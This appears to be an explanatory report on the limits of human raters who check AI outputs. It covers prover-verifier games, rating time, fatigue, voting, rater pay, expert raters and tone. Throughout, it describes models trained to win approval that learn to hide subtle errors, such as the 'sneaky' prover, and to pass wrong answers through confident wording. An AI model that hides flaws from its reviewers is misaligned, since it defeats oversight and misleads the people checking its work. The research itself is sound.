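If people should accept only what they can check, developers can train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues, also at OpenAI, first showed why this might be necessary. They trained a large model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for reaching the correct final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, and they were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on the starting model's. OpenAI's summary of the work, *prover verifier games improve legibility*, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

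This reward was accurate, unlike the rewards that misled raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The solutions became hard to check because the model got no reward for keeping them readable.

The remedy is a game between two models. The prover, a large model, writes solutions, and the verifier, a small model with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, estimates whether they are correct. The game is meant to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it, so its false approval rate is zero.

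Each round of training has two steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

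The sneaky solutions then go into the next verifier's training data, so each verifier learns from the tricks that worked on earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the game, a stable outcome has both properties. The proof assumes the prover can be any function, which is not true of real language models, so what happens in practice has to be tested by experiment.

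Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and new provers trained only to deceive it needed more and more training to succeed. By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and contractors judged its solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

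The sneaky prover improved too. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones contained a single subtle one, such as an equation that misstated a sentence of the problem. Contractors judged these solutions less accurately from round to round, though this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. The training that makes an honest model easier to check therefore also produces a model that is better at hiding errors, so whether raters benefit depends on which model's solutions they are checking.

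When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool in later rounds, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict its mistakes. When it was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak provers. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would fix both problems. If they are right that a very weak verifier may be unable to check answers at all, the same could be true of a person judging a far more capable model.

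The method also requires known correct answers during training. Grade-school math has an answer key, but developers rely on raters mostly for tasks that have none. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to write checkable solutions in math would also do so in other subjects, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this. Without an answer key, training for readable answers could make arguments more coherent but no more often correct, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

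Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might come from using one text both to work out the answer and to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests a way to separate the two tasks. One model solves the problem and stays fixed, and a second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check. The solutions became more readable without any loss of accuracy. But the researchers judged readability only by inspection and left tests with human raters to future work, so it is unclear whether raters would benefit. The researchers also suspect that part of the original tax arose because the earlier prover could not reason privately before writing its solution. If so, the tax could be smaller for current models, which usually reason at length before answering.

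### Where checking stays easier

Checking is most likely to stay easier when the chain of reasoning is short. A rater with ten minutes has two minutes for each step of a five-step argument and 12 seconds for each step of a 50-step one. False alarms also add up. If a rater wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, he will object to about 10% of correct five-step arguments and 64% of correct 50-step ones. A rater who sees his objections fail so often has good reason to start letting doubtful steps through. (In debates between models, a dishonest side can take this further with arguments too tangled to refute.)

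A flaw is also easier to find when it is in one place. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score the sneaky prover's solutions piece by piece. The average score rose over the rounds, but the lowest-scoring piece still scored very badly. A quick reader of the whole solution may miss an error that shows up when that piece is read alone. Omissions are harder to find this way. Saunders and colleagues describe a summary that said a story was set in a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in a video game. Every part of that summary could pass inspection, and only someone who had read the story would know what was missing.

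Automated tests let a rater check an answer without following its reasoning. But they reveal only the flaws that show up on the inputs someone thinks to try, as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment found. They also do not help with work that is unsafe to run or whose results take years to appear. Leike discusses a hypothetical AI system that designs a drug it cannot explain, where human trials would miss side effects that take a long time to develop.

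Finally, the checker needs to know what a flaw would look like. Leike himself points to nutritional supplements, many of which don't contain what the label claims. Buyers don't have the laboratory equipment needed to detect this, and poor products fill the market. Spending more time reading the label doesn't help buyers find out what is in the pills.

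## How much do more time and structured deliberation help raters?

More time helps raters catch flaws they would notice if they looked closely, but it does little for flaws they lack the knowledge to recognize, unless they use the time to look things up. A rater who skims a 200-line program may overlook a loop that stops one step early, which he would catch if he read that line carefully. But he may read a call to a library function slowly and still not know that the function no longer checks its input.

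A simple formula shows how differently extra minutes pay off. Suppose the chance that a rater catches a flaw within t minutes is

ceiling × (1 − e^(−t/5))

The ceiling is the share of such flaws that the rater would catch with unlimited time. The 5 means that he catches 63% of that share in the first five minutes. The numbers below are invented, based on a ceiling of 95% for attention flaws and 30% for knowledge flaws, with equal numbers of each at the start.

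| Minutes per output | Attention flaws caught | Knowledge flaws caught | Knowledge flaws as a share of all missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 14% | 60% |
| 10 | 82% | 26% | 81% |
| 50 | 95% | 30% | 93% |

Raters who check for 10 minutes instead of 3 catch 39 more of every 100 attention flaws but only 12 more of every 100 knowledge flaws. Another 40 minutes catches 13 more attention flaws and 4 more knowledge flaws per 100. The last column matters for training because the flaws raters miss are the ones they approve. With a longer check, raters miss fewer flaws, but a larger share of those they miss are ones they can't recognize however long they look.

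McAleese and colleagues offer some evidence on which kind is more common. They read reviews by paid programmers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per answer but caught fewer bugs than AI models did. Based on their impression of the reviews rather than a count, they attributed most of the shortfall to three causes. The largest was that the programmers wrote shorter reviews, followed by missing knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and then by bugs that were hard to spot.

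### Timed and untimed readers

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used for their reading task, provides the clearest measurement of the effect of time. Pang, Parrish and colleagues recruited 45 online workers to answer four-option questions about long stories and articles. In the timed version, workers read the question first and then had 45 seconds with the passage, enough to skim it or search for a word. They answered 48.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In the untimed version, workers read the whole passage, answered all 20 questions about it, and agreed with the final answer key 91.2% of the time.

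The untimed work took 50 to 60 minutes per passage, or about three minutes per question. Timed questions took a little over a minute each, including the time to read the question. So workers spent two to three times as long and got nearly twice as many answers right. The untimed work took only three minutes per question because each passage had 20 questions. Three minutes helps much less when a rater has to read a new passage for each question.

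The researchers also built part of the gap into the dataset by paying question writers a bonus for questions that hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right. Such questions test attention almost by design, since the answer is in the text. The result shows that more time can close a large gap of this kind, but not whether it helps raters catch flaws that require outside knowledge.

Timed workers also improved from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last without more time, probably because they learned to search better. The researchers removed weak workers, which may explain part of the rise.

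Smaller increases in time may not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave workers two-option questions on the same kind of passage and tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot. Accuracy hardly changed, and it was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. In the main experiment, most workers answered before the 90-second limit, so a longer limit would not have helped them, and workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. The formula above doesn't fit this task well, because it predicts a clear gain between one minute and two. Readers may learn almost nothing until they have read enough to follow the story.

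Pointing readers to relevant text worked better. Some workers also saw short quotations that hired writers had picked to support each option. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers, workers answered 73.3% correctly with the quotations and 68.0% without them. Across all questions, the median time fell from 69 seconds to 54. Those times leave out the work of the writers, who needed about an hour per passage to prepare an argument and quotations for some 14 questions, or around four minutes for each option they defended. The arguments did not improve accuracy beyond what the quotations had achieved.

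Most recent studies record how long people take instead of setting it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether texts were true were right 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% when they took less. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges decided which of two texts looked more human, and the fastest quarter of their responses, made in under 10.6 seconds, were close to chance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), among people overseeing an AI agent, those who caught a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure, tended to spend longer on the task.

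All of these people set their own pace. Someone who notices something odd will slow down to look at it, so the extra time may be a result of catching the flaw rather than a cause. The same doubt applies to software inspection, where engineers have long advised reviewers to read no more than a few hundred lines of code an hour because faster reviewers find fewer defects. The slower reviewers may also be more careful.

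*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports a related difficulty. It varied the length of the AI answers people had to check, but longer answers also take longer to read, so it could not separate the effect of length from that of time.

No published study appears to have varied rating time on outputs from a model trained against raters, which is the case that matters most here. Wen and colleagues' readers used their full three minutes, so a longer limit might have helped them. Invented quotations look like attention flaws, because a patient reader can check them against the passage. The bugs in programs that passed every test the raters thought of look more like knowledge flaws, so a rater with another hour might only have written more tests like the first ones.

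### Fatigue and rare flaws

The formula assumes raters are equally attentive every minute, but they tire and their minds drift. The evidence that they get worse during a session is mixed. *Can Humans Detect AI?* divided each judge's session into thirds and found no change, with judges choosing one kind of text 45.9%, 45.7% and 46.0% of the time. These rates are all close to 50%, so the judges had little skill to lose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) quotes programmers who find reviewing an AI agent's code "stultifying" and feel distant from the code they are supposed to check. These self-reports don't show how many errors the programmers missed.

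Attention can also fade within a few items. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after they saw the agent fail visibly, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The counts are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

For two decades, psychologists have studied a related problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

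Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss targets more often when they are rare. They separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. Rarity raised the criterion sharply (a standardized effect of 1.80), but its effect on sensitivity was small and not distinguishable from zero (0.13). The shift in criterion may be overstated, since smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

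Suppose a rater's evidence of a flaw is, on average, two standard deviations stronger for flawed outputs than for sound ones, and she sets her criterion for flagging halfway between the two averages. She catches 84% of the flaws and wrongly flags 16% of the sound outputs. If she then shifts her criterion to demand 0.8 standard deviations more evidence, she catches 58% and wrongly flags 4%. She can tell flawed outputs from sound ones as well as before, but her false approval rate has risen from 16% to 42%.

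If rating works the same way, raters will catch a smaller share of flaws as a model improves and its flaws become rarer. This is an inference, because the studies used letters, shapes, baggage and medical images rather than arguments or code. Rarity also can't explain the results in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where about half the answers were wrong.

Feedback also complicates the comparison. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they were right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks shifted the other way and began to count borderline cases as targets. Nobody can give raters of open-ended work a correct answer for every item, so those raters might become either too lenient or too fussy.

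The remedies employers might try first have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one research team to improve detection of rare targets, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection, and false alarms rose too. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which forced delays reduced the shift, but in their own analysis neither time limits nor professional experience reliably changed it.

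Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on common and rare targets and linked most of the misses to drifting attention. Longer time limits would not fix this, because attention can drift however much time people have.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, warn that these misses pass into the labels used to train AI. The same group's *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (2026) describes a way to correct them afterwards. Workers judge the probability that a blood cell is diseased, and the researchers adjust each worker's probabilities using images with known answers:

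ln(f / (1 − f)) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the worker's judgment and f is the corrected one. β offsets a habit of leaning toward "yes" or "no", and α corrects over- or underconfidence. With α and β both at 1, a judgment of 20% becomes 40%. The researchers say the correction improves both the labels and the models trained on them. But a rater who misses a flaw gives that output the same low probability of being flawed as a sound one, and the correction raises both equally.

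### Second ratings and discussion

When one rater's mind wanders, another's may not, so employers often pay for several independent ratings and take a majority vote. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, majority votes wrongly marked fewer findings as present than any single annotator did, even when the vote left out the most experienced one. Voting removes errors that few raters share. With flaws that most raters miss, it makes things worse, as some invented rates for three independent raters show:

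| | One rater | At least two of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a flaw that each catches 70% of the time | 70% | 78% | 97% |
| Flags a flaw that each catches 30% of the time | 30% | 22% | 66% |
| Wrongly flags a sound output (10% each) | 10% | 3% | 27% |

A majority vote improves detection only if each rater is more likely than not to catch the flaw. Rejecting an output whenever even one rater objects catches far more flaws, but it also rejects over a quarter of the sound outputs.

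Real raters also share mistakes. Individually, Pang and colleagues' untimed readers were right 91.2% of the time. If they had erred independently, a majority of three would have been right about 97.8% of the time. When the researchers recruited three new readers per question, the majority was right 93.5% of the time. Some of the shortfall may be because the 91.2% figure overstates individual accuracy, since the readers' own votes helped set the answer key. Still, a gain of about two points is small for three times the work, about nine minutes per question instead of three.

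Discussion among raters is meant to preserve a valid objection that only one rater raises, without accepting every false alarm. In the crowdsourcing system MicroTalk (2016), workers answer a question, write a justification, and reconsider their answer after reading an opposing justification. In Cicero (2019), another such system, workers who disagree debate in a live chat. Both teams reported that workers became more accurate than they had been alone. But the tasks had short, definite answers, such as whether a sentence says that a person lived in a certain place, and no model had learned to make the wrong answers persuasive.

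When raters discuss a hidden flaw, much depends on whether the objection is easy to check. Other raters can check "line 40 crashes on an empty list" in seconds, but they have nothing to test in "the argument feels weak", and the more confident person may win. Letting other raters check an objection is a better reason to ask for written justifications than hoping that writing makes raters think harder, since the workers in *Aligning to Illusions* readily justified choices they had never made.

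Discussion adds little labor because only split votes need it. Suppose three raters spend ten minutes each on an output and then talk for five minutes if they disagree. At the false alarm rate in the table, they disagree on 27% of sound outputs, so discussion adds an average of about four minutes of labor per sound output to the 30 they have already spent. Most of the labor goes into getting three opinions. If none of the three knows enough to recognize a flaw, they will all approve the output without discussing it.

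### Splitting an output into parts

Employers can also divide the output instead of adding people, so that a rater answers many small questions rather than one large one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works out mathematically when a review split into local checks can certify a claim that a single overall check on the same budget can't. Each check that a claim passes is evidence that it is true, but more checks also produce more false alarms, so adding checks eventually does harm.

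Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each check exposes a false claim half the time, wrongly rejects a true one 1% of the time, and is independent of the others. Four checks let through 6.3% of false claims, and six reject 5.9% of true ones. Five let through 3.1% of false claims and reject 4.9% of true ones, so only five checks keep both error rates under 5%. If finding the flaw depends on knowledge and each check exposes it only 5% of the time, five checks let through 77% of false claims.

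Splitting a judgment into parts can add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared two long answers and marked the passages they liked and disliked in each. This took 455 seconds, against 419 for only picking the better answer. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, so one item produced an average of 10.4 training comparisons instead of one. However, these comparisons all come from the same reading, and the model doesn't rewrite flaws that the annotator overlooked. The small difference also suggests that annotators spend most of their time reading, which splitting doesn't remove.

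The evidence that splitting helps people catch more errors is weaker. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared plain written reasoning with interactive layouts. People were more accurate with the interactive layouts for most types of error, but the differences within individual types were not statistically significant.

*Who Thinks First?* (2026) compared structure with delay. Some people used an ordinary chatbot, some used one that stayed locked until they had engaged with the task, and some used one that unlocked after a matching wait. Evaluating a passage then took 22.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, 17.4 with the one that required engagement, and 20.3 with the one that required only a wait. People who had to engage first had higher accuracy per minute than users of the ordinary chatbot on all three of the study's measures,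 but they outperformed the wait-only group on only one. Accuracy per minute rises when people finish sooner, even if they catch no more errors, so these results are stronger evidence that structure saves time than that it helps people find flaws.

Checking part by part remains weak at catching omissions. Readers in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a missing premise harder to spot than a contradiction or an invented claim. Language models had the same trouble, catching only 31% of omissions when asked in general terms to check the reasoning. They caught 79% when the instructions listed types of error, and the false alarm rate was 20% in both cases. A similar list might help human raters notice omissions, but the study compared instructions only for models.

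## How do pay and quotas affect what raters miss?

Many raters earn a flat fee per task or have to finish within a time limit, and they usually earn nothing extra for finding a subtle flaw. Workers have described these conditions in some detail, but there is much less evidence on whether the conditions make models better at fooling raters.

### How companies organize rating work

AI developers typically buy rating work from vendors instead of employing raters themselves. GlobalLogic and Telus supply raters to Google, and platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier sign up freelancers for whichever client has work. GlobalLogic in turn hires some of its raters through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity.

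The report draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews, carried out between April and July 2025. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. The percentages are a rough guide because the researchers recruited through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints were probably more likely to answer, and because the sample included content writers and safety evaluators as well as raters.

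Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor who checks facts for Google all day has five minutes per task. A Telus worker described getting five minutes to review a video that could run for three hours, and believed that any time beyond the five minutes went unpaid. If so, a rater who spent ten minutes on such a task would earn $7 an hour at the $14 hourly rate that two other Telus workers reported. On some Outlier projects, a task expired at its time limit, and a worker who ran over lost the pay for the whole task.

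Workers also had trouble finding out what counted as good work. Only 14% of respondents said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, usually without pay, and one former Outlier worker was reinstated after three months only because a manager intervened. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, said the platform explains little about suspensions in order to stop scammers. Withholding explanations can make it harder for cheaters to avoid the next check, but it also keeps honest raters from learning from their mistakes.

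Bianet's October 2026 article on the platforms shows that these problems affect well-qualified freelancers too. After the client cut the time per task, the communications expert it describes went from billing 20 hours a week to billing three hours in her final two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about changing rubrics, and colleagues worried a single badly scored task could end their contract. Another freelancer, at the Russian company Yandex, was paid less but had stable work and good team leaders for two years, until the project ended without notice.

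A class action accuses Scale AI of promising $25 to $40 an hour and then using algorithms to reduce or deny payments, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement over contractors' status and unpaid time but denied liability, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel is a law firm that seeks clients among such workers.

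### What the laboratories don't publish

In a reply to concerns about its raters, quoted by Android Authority in December 2024, Google said that the ratings help measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its algorithms. Google's help page similarly explains that raters' responses are used to evaluate changes to web search and don't directly affect how results are ranked. This is consistent with the account of a Telus rater in the union's report, who sees the results of two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them.

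If the reply is accurate, Google's raters have less influence on a model's flaws than raters whose judgments feed a reward model. The reply's word "directly" doesn't rule out that ratings used to measure a system also determine which version Google releases, and a developer who picks the better-rated of two versions may pick the one whose flaws are harder to see. But developers make that choice only occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning selects among huge numbers of outputs.

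Android Authority reported on a change in the rules for rating Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters used to skip prompts that required expertise they didn't have. GlobalLogic then told them not to skip these prompts and, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, to rate the parts they understood. A rater who can follow the prose of an answer about drug doses but not the pharmacology will then base the score on the prose.

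No leading laboratory appears to publish how long its raters get per judgment, what they earn, or how much of its training data comes from people paid a flat fee. In 2023 Google told NPR that its suppliers manage all employment terms for raters, including pay, KQED reported. The size of the workforce isn't public either, though The Nation (2025) published one estimate of up to 12,000 AI contractors at Google. Workers often can't disclose these details because they sign nondisclosure agreements. A union filing that Fortune (2025) covered alleges that GlobalLogic restricted its raters' online "social spaces" after one rater circulated a survey about pay.

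Conditions also vary too much for a few accounts to represent the whole industry. The programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study at OpenAI took a median of about 50 minutes per answer, ten times as long as the Google fact-checker gets. According to *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, the best-paying platform in late 2026 typically advertised 4.35 times the hourly rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

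### What a flat fee rewards

The platform Outlier pays by the hour or by the task, depending on the project. Mindrift, another platform, pays a fixed amount per task and tells contributors that faster workers will earn more than the quoted hourly figure. Suppose a task is priced at $5 because it should take ten minutes. The table shows a rater's hourly earnings under four pay rules, assuming another task is always waiting.

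| Pay rule | 5-minute check | 10-minute check | 30-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 an hour | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $30 an hour, but at most 10 minutes paid | $30 | $30 | $10 |
| Flat $5 | $60 | $30 | $10 |
| Flat $5, task expires after 20 minutes | $60 | $30 | $0 |

The second rule penalizes a slow check as much as a flat fee does, although the job is nominally paid by the hour. Lower rates for extra time have a similar effect. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that some Outlier job ads in the UK warn that lower rates may apply in "project overtime phases".

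Tasks are often scarce. Two-thirds of the workers in the union's survey spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, mostly without pay. A rater with no other task waiting loses little by checking slowly. But if tasks go to whoever claims them first, as on the project that Bianet describes, finishing quickly also helps a rater get the next one.

Mindrift pays only after a submission passes a quality check, so raters can't get paid for just clicking through tasks. This gives them a reason to catch flaws a reviewer would notice, but they lose no pay for missing flaws the reviewer would also miss. Reviewers may have more reason to be careful. Alignerr, for example, pays some labelers per finished task but always pays reviewers by the hour.

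A standard economic account of this problem comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a job with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured parts, the worker moves effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can then be better than any bonus, even for workers who respond strongly to money. Their argument requires that the parts compete for the worker's time and that she would do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. A timer measures a rater's speed exactly, but nobody measures how many hidden flaws she finds, because nobody has a list of them.

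An employer could pay for each flaw found, but the bonus would have to be large. Suppose 20 extra minutes of checking reveal an additional flaw in one output out of 20. On the flat fee, the rater gives up $10 of other work each time she spends those minutes, so she breaks even only if the bonus is $200. She would also have a 36% chance of finding no additional flaw in her first 20 long checks. Paying for her time would cost the employer the same $200 per additional flaw, on average, without exposing her to that risk.

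Bonuses for finding flaws also tempt raters to report flaws that aren't there. A former Outlier worker in the union's report had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. A worker near the end of that time has a strong reason to count a borderline answer as a failure.

### Do higher pay and bonuses improve checking?

In the best-known experiment on pay in crowd work, reported in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different rates to put traffic-camera images in order or solve word puzzles. Better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why they didn't feel better paid. But workers paid for each completed puzzle did better work, for less money, than workers paid for each word they found.

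These were simple tasks for very small sums, and the experiment varied the rate only for people who had already come to the site. Higher pay might also attract different people. (Whether specialists are harder to fool is a separate matter.)

Bonuses for accuracy have a better record on tasks where extra effort improves the work. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) ran randomized experiments on the same marketplace. Bonuses for quality improved proofreading, in which workers looked for typos that the researchers had planted, but didn't help on tasks where extra effort makes little difference. The researchers also concluded that workers on a flat fee often behave as if their pay depended on quality, because they expect the employer to reject poor work.

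Raters can catch typing errors by reading carefully, though, and a bonus can't give them the knowledge they need to recognize other flaws. The researchers also knew where every error was. An employer can pay for accuracy only on items with known answers, and most rating work has few of those.

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing how pay affects raters who judge a model trained to win human approval. They paid raters more for correct verdicts, but the raters still approved many more of the models' wrong answers after this training than before it. Raters can therefore be fooled even when their pay rewards accuracy. The study didn't vary the bonus, so raters on a flat fee might have done even worse.

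An employer without known answers to check raters against may be tempted to pay them for agreeing with each other, which discourages them from reporting hidden flaws. Suppose three raters judge an output independently, each has a 30% chance of noticing its flaw, and each earns a bonus for matching the majority. A rater who notices the flaw will match the majority 51% of the time if she reports it and 91% of the time if she approves the output. A reviewer who knows less than the rater creates a similar incentive. In one case, a non-specialist marked down an answer by a former Outlier worker who specialized in business, and managers recommended doing more good tasks to raise the average instead of appealing.

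### Raters who let AI do the rating

A rater paid $5 a task who pastes it into a chatbot and copies the verdict can finish in a minute, which works out to $300 an hour. Hourly pay removes that gain, but the chatbot still saves effort. According to Mint's January 2026 story *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to critique AI. Its spokeswoman says the company has caught some doing so, but she gave no figure.

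Better measurements of how often crowd workers use AI come from writing tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognize AI text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Their follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), put the figure at about 30%. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying and pasting harder. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on another site, Prolific, and about a third admitted to having used AI for open-ended survey questions.

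These figures may not carry over to rating. Summarizing a medical abstract is more tedious than picking the better of two answers, so workers are more tempted to use a chatbot for it. But a verdict gives a classifier much less text to examine, so copying one from a chatbot is harder to detect. Chatbots have also improved since 2023. The software on the computers of Mercor's contractors can't detect what a rater types into a phone.

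Secret AI use doesn't necessarily make ratings worse. In McAleese and colleagues' study, AI models caught more bugs than paid programmers, so a hurried rater with a chatbot may catch more ordinary errors than one without. But it does make ratings less independent. If a third of raters secretly use the same chatbot, at least two members of a three-person panel will be using it 26% of the time. The chatbot then decides the majority vote whatever the third person thinks, while the developer still counts three human opinions. If the chatbot is related to the model in training, it may also miss the same flaws the model makes.

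Developers can test how often a critique model they supply errs, but when raters secretly use an AI model, the developers don't know which model it is or how often it errs. They may then treat that model's tendencies as a human standard for training another AI system.

### From working conditions to exploitable models

Time caps may do more damage than flat fees because they stop even careful raters from taking longer. Suppose a certain kind of wrong answer contains a flaw that takes 20 minutes to find. If every rater has to stop at ten minutes, they all approve it, and it earns as much reward as a correct answer. If they instead get a flat fee with no cap, and a quarter of them take 30 minutes anyway, out of pride or caution, only 75% approve the wrong answer. A correct answer that everyone approves then earns more reward, and training can use that difference.

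This is an inference from how training works, and no experiment confirms it. Workers in the union's survey reported that they lacked time and training, but the researchers didn't measure their errors. The report's headline figure, that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, includes people to whom this happens about once a month. For 46%, it happens several times a week or more.

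Poor ratings may have causes other than pay. One AI fact-checker in Florida guessed that 75% of poor or unusable work comes from bad instructions. If that guess is even roughly right, clearer guidelines would help more than a higher rate. Some time limits may also make no difference, since most workers in Parrish and colleagues' reading experiment answered before their 90-second limit. Developers may also discard the hastiest ratings before training, though outsiders can't tell how often.

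A direct test would have two groups of raters judge the same outputs, one paid a flat fee with a cap and the other paid by the hour. Researchers would train a model on each set of ratings and have experts with ample time count the errors each group had approved. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

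## Are expert raters harder to fool?

Experts are much harder to fool about some kinds of error because they can catch flaws that other people wouldn't recognize however long they looked. But experienced professionals give up correct judgments when a wrong answer comes with convincing evidence, and a change in how developers train a model can remove the signs that experts rely on. AI companies now also pay many experts to write criteria for an AI grader instead of judging answers themselves, which gives models something new to exploit.

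### Knowledge compared with effort

GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, helps separate knowledge from effort because the specialists who wrote it tried to make the answers impossible to find with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after a correction made in hindsight. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

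Half an hour of searching therefore raised accuracy about nine points above guessing, while training in the field raised it 40. In Pang and colleagues' reading task, people without special knowledge went from 48% to 91% once they had time to read the passage. Missing knowledge matters less often in ordinary rating work than in GPQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard to answer by searching.

These scores allow a rough estimate of how useful each group's ratings would be in training. Suppose a rater works out her own answer to every question and approves the model's answer only if it matches. Suppose also that when she is wrong, she is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options, whatever the model picked.

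| | Specialist | Skilled person from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 65% | 34% |
| Rejects a correct answer | 35% | 66% |
| Approves a wrong answer | 12% | 22% |
| Training signal left (1 − both error rates) | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The specialist's ratings provide more than four times as much signal. In practice both numbers would be lower, because a question that leads the model to a particular wrong answer will often lead the rater to the same one.

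Models now do better on such questions than the specialists did. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Artificial Analysis lists the human scores of 65% and 34% beside the models' results, but those come from the full set. Diamond contains only questions that the specialists got right and most of the others got wrong, so human scores on it would mean little.

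As a rough comparison, if the model is right 96% of the time and the specialist in the table 65%, she would reject 88% of the model's wrong answers. But wrong answers would be so rare that about nine in ten of the answers she rejected would be correct. She could avoid many of these mistakes by reading the model's reasoning before deciding, though she might then also accept reasoning that is convincing but wrong.

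### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone alone can hide errors. They had language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer questions such as how to make sloe gin. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked the outputs that contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

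| Instruction to the model | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

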